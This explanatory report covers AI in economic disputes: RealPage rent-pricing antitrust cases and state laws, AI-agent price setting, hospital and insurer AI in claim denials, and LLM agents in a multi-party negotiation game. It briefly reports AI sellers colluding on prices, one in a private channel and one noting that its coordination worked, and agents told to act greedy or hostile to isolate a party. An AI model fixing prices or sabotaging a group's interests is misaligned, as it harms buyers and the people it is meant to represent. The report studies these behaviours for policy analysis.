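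The settlement money covers people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use the software, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Spread over 4.2 million apartments, it comes to about $86 each before legal fees. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month applied throughout the period, the tenants of one apartment overpaid by about $2,100. The settlement recovers about 4% of that sum, though any settlement would be discounted for the chance that the tenants might have lost. Tenants in buildings without the software get nothing, even if it raised their rents.

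Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that in July 2026 a federal judge ruled that the private deals made by the tenants' lawyers barred five attorneys general from bringing claims on residents' behalf. The attorneys general may still seek fines and court orders.

### New York's ban and California's narrower law

New York was the first state to forbid landlords to set residential rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". The law took effect in December 2025. It covers the pooling of landlords' data for pricing, whether the data are public or private, according to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*.

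RealPage sued before the law took effect. According to Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), the company argued that a recommendation is speech and that the state was violating the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice. New York replied that it was regulating conduct that harmed competition.

On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni sided with RealPage and temporarily blocked the provision on landlords. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech, even though software generates them. A state may restrict commercial speech only if the restriction fits its purpose reasonably well, and she thought RealPage was likely to show that this one did not. She called the decision a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage opposes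 the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries but forbids less. It regulates "common pricing algorithms", which Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* defines as those that have two or more users and draw on competitors' data. Using one is illegal only as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces someone into adopting the recommended price. Legislators dropped an early draft's ban on algorithms that use competitors' private data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

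California also made lawsuits easier to start. People who allege a conspiracy there no longer have to give facts that rule out that the companies acted independently, as they generally must in federal court. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to charge a high price does not break the law, even if its rivals charge the same. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to support a lawsuit. The plaintiff must also point to facts that suggest an agreement, such as messages between the companies or a decision that would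 make no sense unless the others did the same.

Rivals can form an agreement without talking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, asking each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. Every distributor could see who else had received it, and they complied. The Court held that knowing the plan required joint action and taking part in it was enough to establish an agreement. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the chain as the hub.

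RealPage could be the hub in a similar arrangement, but judges have disagreed about how to treat pricing software. Courts automatically condemn ordinary price-fixing. For less clear-cut arrangements, they use the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The judge in the tenants' case chose the rule of reason because the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, did not always follow the software and had no way to enforce the plan, according to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026). In another case about pricing algorithms, a judge found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged conduct that is automatically illegal, according to Morrison Foerster's *Information Sharing, Pricing Algorithms, and Antitrust Liability*.

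The settlements in the tenants' and federal cases leave the main question undecided. A trial in the District of Columbia might address it, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law does not deal adequately with RealPage's scheme and legislators should write new rules for its most harmful features.

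### Two agents and no message

Autonomous agents could make an agreement harder to find, because they don't need a shared vendor or shared private data. Suppose each of the two lamp shops has its own AI agent set prices, and both agents settle on $15.

If the agents agreed on $15 in messages, as Anthropic's sellers did in their private channel, the case would be fairly easy because the agreement would be explicit. Companies generally answer for what their employees agree to at work, and US antitrust agencies have already argued that the ban on price-fixing applies when an algorithm sets the price instead of a person. A shop would probably still be liable if its software made the agreement.

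If each agent only watched the other's public price, there would probably be no agreement under federal law, even though buyers still pay $5 too much for each lamp. Each shop acted alone, and a human shopkeeper may lawfully check the prices in a rival's window.

Evidence about the owners could change the result. If both shops bought their agents from a vendor that advertised an end to price wars, and each knew the other had done the same, that would resemble the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. A court might infer that the shops had accepted an invitation to keep prices up. A public listing could also be a message, for example if an agent posted that it would return to $15 as soon as its rival did.

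The agents' own notes could also help a plaintiff. Language models often write down why they chose a price, and few human managers would leave a record as frank as the Vending-Bench agent's remark that its price coordination had worked. But if one agent writes that it hopes its rival will follow, the note is evidence only of that agent's intent. To prove an agreement, the plaintiff also needs evidence that the rival accepted.

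California's law would probably not reach the silent lamp shops. If both agents ran on the same language model and read competitors' prices, someone could argue that they were a common pricing algorithm, but sharing a general-purpose model probably isn't enough. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a statement that the law doesn't affect companies' own pricing tools. Even if the agents counted as a common algorithm, a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. Because the law makes it easier to start a lawsuit, it might at least let the plaintiff obtain the agents' notes.

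New York's law goes further because the blocked provision doesn't require an agreement between landlords, but it covers only rents. If gathering several competitors' advertised rents counts as pooling, a landlord could violate the provision by following the advice of an agent that did so, even if no other landlord used one. The provision would then cover silent coordination between landlords' agents. It might also forbid software from gathering the same rents that any leasing manager gathers by reading the listings, which makes the law harder to defend as a good fit for its purpose.

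RealPage's free-speech argument may be weaker for agents that set rents themselves. RealPage won its injunction because its software advises landlords. An agent that changes the rent without asking anyone is not obviously giving advice, so New York could more easily describe its ban as a rule about conduct.

The federal settlement would also do little about such agents, even if its terms applied to every landlord. It restricts private data but not public data, and sellers' agents in several experiments kept prices high using only their rivals' posted prices.

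Calder-Wang and Kim inferred landlords' behaviour from rents because they had no access to RealPage's algorithms, but they suggest that authorities able to audit or subpoena such software could use similar tests to decide where to investigate further. With an AI agent, a regulator could also run copies against a simulated rival to see whether they cut prices when doing so is profitable, or hold back because they expect retaliation. The results could show that an agent keeps prices high on purpose, but to penalise its owner, the regulator would still need evidence of an agreement or a law that does not require one.

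## Hospitals' and insurers' AI systems in disputes over medical claims

In US health care, both sides of a payment dispute have AI, whereas RealPage's software worked for landlords and tenants had nothing similar. Hospitals use AI to bill insurers, and insurers use it to check the bills and refuse some of them. Patients may have to wait for treatment while the two sides argue, and the cost of arguing adds to the premiums that employers and individuals pay.

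### From treatment to payment

For some treatments, a doctor must first get the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation. After treatment, the doctor or hospital sends the insurer a bill, called a claim. A denial is a refusal to approve a treatment or pay a claim, and an appeal is a request for the insurer to reconsider. People with private insurance can also take a denial to a reviewer independent of the plan, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

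The payment depends on codes that describe the patient's illnesses and treatment, and insurers pay more for codes that indicate a complex case. Using codes that exaggerate the case's complexity is called upcoding. An insurer that considers a code too high may pay the rate for a cheaper one, which is called downcoding.

| Step | Hospital's AI | Insurer's AI | What people still sign off |
|---|---|---|---|
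| Prior authorisation | Fills in forms and drafts the medical justification | Sorts requests and recommends decisions | Denials on medical grounds, in many plans |
| Claim | Drafts notes from the doctor's conversation with the patient and suggests codes | Checks the codes and may cut the payment | The hospital's codes, but not always the insurer's cuts |
| Appeal | Picks out denials worth contesting and drafts letters | Drafts explanations of denials | Independent reviews |

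A request for payment, a refusal and a second request amount to bargaining, although hospitals' and insurers' AI systems don't haggle as the agents in Anthropic's office market did. When care has already been given, the insurer has the advantage while the two sides disagree, because it keeps the money until the dispute ends. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) summarises a workshop of hospitals, insurers, technology companies and officials. Several participants had seen "bot wars", in which both sides send more and more automated messages.

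Hospitals and insurers both use AI widely. In a 2024 survey of 93 insurers by state regulators, 84% used it for some purpose. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% used it for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims. The Peterson institute cites a survey of large hospital systems in which all had adopted AI for clinical notes.

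Hospitals seem to spend far more on AI than insurers do. Menlo Ventures, which invests in health technology, estimates that hospital systems spent about $1 billion on AI in 2025 and insurers about $50 million, according to a wire story by Roy and S K. The estimate may miss much of what insurers do with AI, since UnitedHealth alone expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026. HCA, a hospital chain, expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*.

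A clinician's signature on a denial may be a weak safeguard. Mello and colleagues warn that when AI collects the evidence and writes a summary, the reviewer may start with the AI's answer in mind. Insurers may also press reviewers to follow the AI's recommendation. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they use AI on a claim, which makes the AI's errors harder to challenge.

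### Denials that nobody appeals

Insurers initially denied 11.65% of claims from hospitals and doctors in 2025, some within seconds, according to HFMA, an association of health-care finance staff. The Peterson institute estimates that insurers initially deny about one in ten requests for prior authorisation.

The institute also cites figures from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people. Patients and their doctors appealed 12% of prior authorisation denials, and insurers reversed 82% of the denials appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that means 120 appeals and about 98 reversals, leaving about 902 denials in place. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the 82% reversal rate doesn't show that most denials are wrong. Still, at least some of the 880 denials nobody appealed were probably wrong.

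These rates also give insurers a financial incentive to deny too many claims. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $1,000 treatment saves about $902 on average, minus the $40 to $50 it spends on one round of review. The true saving is probably lower, since patients presumably appeal wrongful denials more often than justified ones.

Appeals may be even rarer in other kinds of plans. POZ, a health magazine, cites a KFF analysis in which patients appealed fewer than 1% of denials and lost more than half of those appeals.

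### Lawsuits over automated denials

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm used in deciding how much care UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage patients get after they leave hospital. The estate of one patient, Gene Lokken, and others sued in November 2023. They allege that more than 90% of claim denials were reversed on appeal (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*). This figure covers only appealed denials, though people often repeat it as a 90% error rate for the algorithm.

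No court has settled whether the denials were lawful. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth survived a major challenge, and in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm. In September, Potter (2026) described the case as one of the country's most important health insurance fights in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025) reported that Cigna and Humana also faced lawsuits over AI-based denials, and KFF wrote in May 2026 that such cases were still moving through the courts.

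The US Department of Labor has obtained one settlement, with a large claims administrator it accused of denying claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical need. The settlement set up a fund for people whose claims the company had improperly denied. The company's system was automated but may not have used AI.

Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. The insurer then has less reason to refuse a bad claim than if it were paying with its own money. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and other companies with such plans sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it approved claims it should have refused, according to *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026).

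### Why both sides buy the tools

Suppose a hospital and an insurer can each buy an AI tool that costs 2 and shifts 5 from the other side to its owner. The hospital's tool does this by finding codes that pay more, and the insurer's by finding grounds for denial. If both have a tool, the shifts cancel out. The table gives the hospital's result first and then the insurer's:

| | Insurer doesn't buy | Insurer buys |
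|---|---|---|
| Hospital doesn't buy | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| Hospital buys | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If the insurer has no tool, the hospital gains 3 by buying one and nothing by going without. If the insurer has a tool, the hospital loses 2 by buying its own and 5 by going without. Buying leaves it 3 better off either way. The insurer faces the same choice, so both buy and each loses 2, although both would be better off if neither bought. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game Anthropic's agents played. More generally, if a tool costs c and shifts s from the other side to its owner, both sides buy whenever s is greater than c, and together they waste 2c.

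The hospital and the insurer each waste 2, and none of that money pays for care. The insurer adds its 2 to next year's premiums. The hospital recovers its 2 by charging insurers higher prices, which also end up in premiums. The employers and workers who pay those premiums had no say in either purchase. If hospitals and insurers can pass on the full cost, they have little reason to end the race.

Real AI tools seem to mainly shift money, as the game assumes. According to the Peterson institute, AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the notes, save a doctor only about two hours a year. One hospital system that adopted a scribe billed for more complex visits and earned an extra $1,004 a month per clinician. The $1,004 figure comes from a report on the products of one vendor, Suki, so it may be unusually high.

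A hospital that doesn't use AI can end up with the −5. Some insurers have responded to higher coding with payment cuts that apply to everyone, which the institute says may fall hardest on hospitals without AI. These hospitals tend to be smaller, rural or independent. Like the shoppers without agents, they can lose money because others have an advantage they lack.

### Rival estimates of the cost

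The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers that cover over 100 million people, blames hospitals' AI for $942 million in extra costs to its members in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that $653 million of this came from secondary diagnoses (conditions other than the one that brought the patient to hospital). Among patients who had major bowel surgery, for example, diagnoses of partial blockages rose 55% in under three years. Anaemia diagnoses also rose among these patients, but they did not receive more blood transfusions.

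The association concludes that AI is finding more conditions to bill for and that patients are not sicker. An earlier study, in BCBSA's *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, put the nationwide cost at about $2.3 billion. That study covered claims from 2022 to early 2025, according to HFMA (2026).

Hospitals reject this account. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing and simpler treatment has moved to outpatient clinics. Its measure of patient illness rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. It also accuses insurers of exaggerating illness themselves when this raises their income, and cites a federal advisory commission's finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. Companies that sell coding tools say they correct years of incomplete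 records, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

The insurers' evidence shows that coding has changed but does not prove that the codes are false. Claims don't record whether AI suggested a code, and a tool that detects mild anaemia in blood tests would increase diagnoses without increasing transfusions. Ageing is too slow to explain a 55% rise in under three years. Even accurate codes can raise costs, because insurers agreed to today's prices when hospitals recorded less. An insurer at the Peterson workshop therefore argued for lower prices per code, which would also cut the income of hospitals whose coding had not changed.

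The amounts are modest so far, at less than $5 per person a year when $942 million is spread over 100 million people, although the study covered only hospital stays. Insurers expect the amounts to grow. AJMC (2026) reports a survey in which actuaries at 27 health plans ranked AI-assisted billing as the leading cause of rising costs for 2027.

### Settling claims in seconds

The game assumes the tools do nothing useful, which may be too pessimistic. If each tool also saved its owner 3 in staff time, each side would end up 1 ahead when both bought. The race is wasteful only if the tools save less than they cost.

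AI systems could save a lot of work on prior authorisation. The Peterson institute estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor or hospital $20 to $30. People still handle most requests by phone, fax or other manual means. Rules also differ between insurers. Four large insurers together require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedures, but all four require it for only 3% of them.

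Software could check coverage rules while the patient is still in the room. In the institute's example, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy when the guideline supports 12. The system could immediately approve 12 and list the evidence needed for the other six. Today the doctor might wait days for a refusal. Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information in a trial of its product at Cleveland Clinic. The figures are Optum's own and cover only requests for drugs.

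The process could cost more overall even if AI makes each round cheaper. A round now costs the two sides a combined $60 to $80. If AI halved that but a typical request took three rounds, the total would rise to between $90 and $120. The institute found no evidence yet that AI has lowered the average cost once the price of the tools is included. One health-care provider at its workshop complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, also expects AI to raise billing costs before it saves money (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

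Mello and colleagues recommend automating only approvals. Since insurers approve about nine requests in ten, most patients would get a quick answer. A clinician would decide the rest without seeing an AI summary that recommended denial. This would remove much of the benefit of automated denial while keeping most of the speed. However, it could raise spending if hospitals' AI learned to make every request look routine.

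More than 50 insurers have promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic prior authorisation requests in real time by 2027. Only 40% of prior authorisation transactions are now automated. If that share stayed the same, the promise would cover at most about a third of all such transactions.

### Deadlines and clinicians' decisions

A federal rule finalised in 2024 gives insurers 72 hours to answer an urgent prior authorisation request and seven days to answer any other. It applies to government-backed coverage such as Medicare Advantage and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Medicare officials have proposed deadlines of 24 or 72 hours for drug requests in Medicare Advantage, according to KFF Health News' *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs* (2026). An insurer can still meet these deadlines by denying requests instantly.

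Federal and state rules also limit how insurers use AI to deny care. Medicare Advantage insurers may not judge medical need with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial for lack of medical need. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a physician or another qualified health professional deny, delay or change care for that reason. It also requires that insurers' AI tools take account of the patient's own history and condition rather than rely solely on group data, and that insurers periodically review the tools for accuracy. Illinois also forbids insurers to deny care for lack of medical need using an algorithm alone, and Texas regulators can inspect insurers' AI systems at any time.

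These state laws leave large gaps. Federal law probably overrides them for health plans in which the employer pays claims itself, and KFF notes that these plans cover most workers who get insurance through their job. The laws also focus on medical need, so they may not cover automatic downcoding or a denial for a missing form. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, which could remove some existing protections.

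### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had rarely required approval in advance. In January 2026 it began WISeR, a trial in six states that requires prior authorisation for treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI.

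Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. If that share were 10%, refusing a $1,000 treatment would earn a company $100 and approving it would earn nothing. Three rules are meant to counter this incentive. A clinician must review every denial, poor quality scores reduce a company's pay, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But if patients appealed as rarely as they do in Medicare Advantage, companies would keep their payment for about 90% of denials. By contrast, DARPA's radio networks lost points whenever they caused the satellite station too much interference, without the station having to appeal.

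The trial started badly. In February, Medicare told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. Hospitals in Washington state said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they once completed in about two.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain records of the trial. The records include reports of harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Medicare's letters to the contractors don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. The contractors that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

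Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports a comparison of the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Patients in those states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments studied, though the gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers can't yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring prior authorization.

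The trial is due to run until the end of 2031. The Senate voted in July against considering its repeal, but a House committee had approved a ban on funding it. The law that currently funds the trial expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop the trial.

### AI that appeals for the patient

Patients can now buy AI services to appeal insurers' decisions. Claimable, founded in 2023, charges $50 to write and file an appeal, according to *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026). The patient enters the case details on a website. An AI model trained on insurance law, medical literature and earlier decisions writes a letter, which the company sends to the insurer and sometimes to executives, politicians and journalists.

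Nobody seems to have tested whether such letters succeed more often than ordinary ones. The newsletter AI Healthcare Insider reports more than 6,000 appeals and more than 1,000 reversals but cites no source. If those totals are right and insurers answered every appeal, about one in six succeeded. At that rate, a $50 letter would be worth buying for any denied bill above $300. Even if a tool's letters succeed no more often than a person's, the tool would help if it led people to appeal who would otherwise have given up.

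Wider use of the tools could also change what insurers deny. If patients appealed every denial and still won 82% of the time, an insurer's average saving from wrongly refusing a $1,000 treatment would fall from about $902 to $180, before the cost of the extra reviews. Insurers would then have more reason to approve claims, which would also help patients who never used the tools. But a commentator on KQED expects insurers to respond with more AI of their own, and would prefer a system with fewer denials to begin with. If an insurer answers an automated letter with an automated rejection, the patient could have spent $50 and still be waiting for treatment.

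## Simulated talks over a public building project

The law gives patients the right to appeal a denial, but people affected by a large building project often get a say only if whoever runs the talks includes them. How much influence they then have depends on the voting rules.

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted a classroom negotiation exercise into a game in which six language-model agents bargain over a seaside sports development. They published every party's scores, so anyone can work out who loses from each possible deal.

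### The rules

A company called Eventix wants to build a sports zone on the coast at Aberdeen. Its agent negotiates with agents for the Ministry of Culture and Sport, which would help pay for it, and the city's governor, who broadly supports it. The other three speak for a workers' union, an environmental group called the Green Alliance, and neighbouring cities that fear losing tourists. They have to settle five issues:

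| Issue | Options |
|---|---|
| Government grant | £2 billion, £1.5 billion, £1 billion or none |
| Location | Offshore, mixed or onshore |
| Environment | Some permanent harm, preserve the balance, or enhance |
| Compensation to neighbouring cities | £400 million, £300 million, £200 million, £100 million or none |
| Jobs | All reserved for the union, a 2:1 union ratio, a 1:1 ratio, or no preference |

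These options allow 720 different deals. Each agent has a secret sheet that lists its points for every option and its minimum score (its reservation value). An agent's ideal deal is worth 100 points. If the talks fail, each agent gets its minimum score. Agents may discuss their priorities but not their numbers.

Eventix's agent opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns, four each, in which they support an earlier proposal or make a new one. At the end, Eventix's agent makes a final proposal, which passes if at least five of the six parties reach their minimum. Eventix and the ministry must be among them, so each has a veto, but the deal can still pass if one of the other four falls short. Eventix earns ten extra points if all six reach their minimum.

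### Two deals that pass

Suppose Eventix proposes a £1 billion grant, a mixed location, some permanent harm to the environment, £200 million in compensation and a 1:1 job ratio. A second deal is the same except that the grant is £1.5 billion and the project enhances the environment. The scores are:

| Party | Minimum | First deal | Second deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix (veto) | 55 | 59 | 57 |
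| Ministry (veto) | 65 | 70 | 81 |
| Neighbouring cities | 31 | 53 | 48 |
| Governor | 30 | 59 | 54 |
| Union | 50 | 61 | 71 |
| Green Alliance | 50 | 22 | 77 |

The first deal passes by five to one. The Green Alliance gets 22 points for the mixed location and none for the environment, which leaves it 28 points worse off than if the talks had failed.

The second deal satisfies everyone. With the bonus for unanimity, it is worth 67 points to Eventix, so Eventix would also do better by proposing it. But its agent cannot see the other parties' scores and has to guess that such a deal exists. Taxpayers would pay the extra £500 million, and they are represented only by a ministry that prefers the second deal.

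Of the 720 combinations, 55 can pass. Twelve of these satisfy all six parties, 20 leave out the Green Alliance, 15 the union and eight the neighbouring cities. None leaves out the governor. The Green Alliance is the easiest to leave out because it cares only about location and the environment, and only four of the nine combinations of those two issues meet its minimum.

### What the agents agreed on

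GPT-4, the best model in the original tests, reached a valid final deal in 81% of runs and satisfied all six parties in 33%. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 20% and 8%, partly because its agents often proposed deals below their own minimum. Both models are now only of historical interest. The runs used a version of the game with the same scores but different names.

Abdelnabi and colleagues then told some of the GPT-4 agents to be greedy, or told the environmentalists' agent to be hostile:

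| Change | Valid deal | All six satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 33% |
| Greedy environmentalists | 57% | 30% |
| Greedy developer | 27% | 9% |
| Greedy governor and union | 65% | 15% |
| Hostile environmentalists, free to choose a target | 63% | – |
| Hostile environmentalists, with a set target | 58% | – |

A greedy agent did the most damage when it represented the developer, whose agent writes the final proposal. A greedy environmentalist agent could also push the others into conceding too much. In one run, the developer's agent conceded so much that its final proposal was worth only 49 points to its own side.

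The hostile agent scored more if the talks failed. It was told to isolate one party by pushing for deals that this party would oppose and others might support. When it could choose its own target, the others often noticed that its proposals were unusual and sided with the majority. It did better against an assigned target, especially when it wanted the same things as the developer and the ministry, and the target then got a lower score in the final deal.

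Two later studies repeated the experiment, mostly with small or open models. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) got valid deals in eight of ten runs with GPT-4o mini and seven of ten with Llama 3.3. They also noticed that the agents never vote. The software counts a party as accepting if the final deal meets that party's minimum, so the other five agents can affect the result only by persuading the developer's agent.

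García and colleagues then had the developer's agent write a proposal without talking to anyone. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in 90% of runs after a single round of reasoning, compared with 80% after full talks. The description of the game already reveals much of what each party wants, such as the environmentalists' worries about marine animals. Ten runs are too few to show that skipping the talks is better, but the talks seem to have added very little. That is discouraging for the Green Alliance, whose agent can influence the outcome only by persuading others.

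Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, confirmed that greedy and hostile agents hurt the group. But the ranking of models changed from one version of the game to another, so the game is a poor way to compare models. The paper also reports two faults in the original scoring code. The code lowered the developer's minimum by ten points, and if the developer's last proposal was unreadable, it counted an earlier one. Both faults inflate the success rate, so the original 81% may be too high.

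Nobody seems to have published results for this game with the leading models of late 2026. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tried a different task, in which three agents had to divide goods fairly. Only 4.2% of attempts succeeded, and the researchers treated the results as unusable.

### No seat, a seat, or a veto

The published scores show how much the Green Alliance's position matters. The table counts the deals that could pass under different rules, with Eventix and the ministry keeping their vetoes throughout:

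| Green Alliance's position | Deals that can pass | Of these, deals that meet its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, and one other party may be left out | 73 | 35 (48%) |
| No agent, and the other five must all agree | 32 | 12 (38%) |
| An agent without a veto (the actual rule) | 55 | 35 (64%) |
| An agent with a veto | 35 | 35 (100%) |

The Green Alliance's seat has some value even without a veto, because Eventix needs its consent whenever the union or the neighbouring cities refuse. If everyone else is satisfied, Eventix can ignore it. A veto rules out the 20 deals that exclude the Alliance, but 35 remain.

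These are counts of possible deals, and agents may not choose among them evenly. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the game without the environmentalists' agent, but only to make it easier. All five remaining parties were satisfied in 66% of GPT-4's runs, twice the rate with all six. The researchers did not report how the deals affected the environment, and no study seems to compare all three positions on that measure.

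The nearest thing to a test of the veto is *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). Three agents each represented a group. One of them chose a plan to put to the vote, and if it failed, every group got a fallback payoff. In 12 games with conflicting interests, only one of eight plans made all three groups better off. Ali ran each game twice under each voting rule with GPT-4.1, once with the agents' messages visible to the proposer and once without:

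| Rule | Offers that passed | Offers that passed at one group's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 of 24 | 15 |
| Unanimity | 2 of 24 | 0 |

Under majority rule, every deal that passed left one group worse off than its fallback, even though that group had an agent and a vote. A veto prevented these losses, but 22 of the 24 votes then ended with no deal. A plan that would have helped everyone was always available.

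A second experiment traced such failures to the proposer. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second group's agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first group's agent, which chose which plan went to a vote, instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group's agent voted no, so everyone got the fallback. Another plan on the list would have given the proposer 57 points instead of 41 and still left the other two groups better off than under the fallback.

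Ali ran 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B. In all 60, the agent at risk of a loss asked for a plan that would help everyone, but only six games ended with one. When the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31, which is about as good as picking a plan at random, since two of the four plans helped everyone. Neither model was among the strongest available, and a stronger one might find the compromise unaided. Under majority rule, however, a stronger proposer might just as easily be better at finding the plan that leaves out the weakest group.

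### How well agents speak for people

The Green Alliance's agent has an easy job because its score sheet lists exactly what the group wants. Real residents and campaigners don't come with a score sheet, so somebody has to ask them what they want or the agent has to guess.

Researchers have used AI agents to stand in for people in several kinds of public decision, usually without checking the agents closely against the people they represent. In urban planning, *Intelli-Planner* (2026) used GPT-3.5 agents to rate how satisfied different groups would be with a plan. In 50 samples, the agents' ratings matched the judgement of ordinary residents 86% of the time. But the residents were judging the reasons the model had given, which is an easier test to pass than one in which residents state their own views first. *AGORA* (2026) simulates debates about public transport to test how sensitive a planning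 process is to its rules, and does not claim that its agents behave realistically.

In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025), language models played farmers along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Upstream farmers who irrigate more fields leave less water for farms and fish downstream. The researchers compared four ways of simulating the farmers and found that they produced very different behaviour. A planner's conclusions about what farmers want could therefore depend on the method used. Telling a model to be altruistic or rational changed its behaviour less than changing the payoffs did.

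*Who Speaks for the Water?* (2026) models another river basin, the Longaví in Chile, and gives some actors more influence over the debate than others. This is realistic, but it means the simulation's designers decide how much influence each group has.

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns position papers into games about climate talks. The position papers came from a negotiation exercise rather than from governments, and ordinary algorithms played the games instead of language models. The results are useful for comparing bargaining methods, but they are not evidence of what any country's people want.

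The best test of accuracy is *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which used recent models. The researchers had GPT-6 Sol play 640 invented Koreans and asked each agent eight policy questions from national surveys, four of them about the environment. Within each demographic group, the agents' answers differed from those of real people by 29 percentage points on average. On one question about climate technology, 12% of the agents chose an answer that 51% of real people had chosen.

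The agents were no better at showing how groups differ. In 110 comparisons where the survey found that one group favoured a position more than another, the agents got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51. For example, agents aged 60 and over were the least likely to prefer tougher environmental penalties to voluntary efforts, at 32%. Among real people of that age, 53% preferred tougher penalties, slightly more than among people aged 19 to 29. The five other models did about as badly.

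Jang and colleagues also built agents from the detailed survey answers of 498 people connected with a 2017 public deliberation on two Korean nuclear reactors. These agents still did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

Debates between the simulated Koreans looked convincing, and 35 to 50% of the agents changed their position. But with five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same even when agents could not see what the others said. Jang and colleagues suggest using such agents to raise arguments rather than to predict public opinion.

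That limit seems sensible. A stand-in for the Green Alliance could use general knowledge alone to remind the developer that seals live in the bay. It should not agree to the seals' removal or to a level of compensation on behalf of people it has never spoken to. A stand-in that guesses wrong may be worse than none, because the developer can then claim that the residents were represented and accepted the deal.

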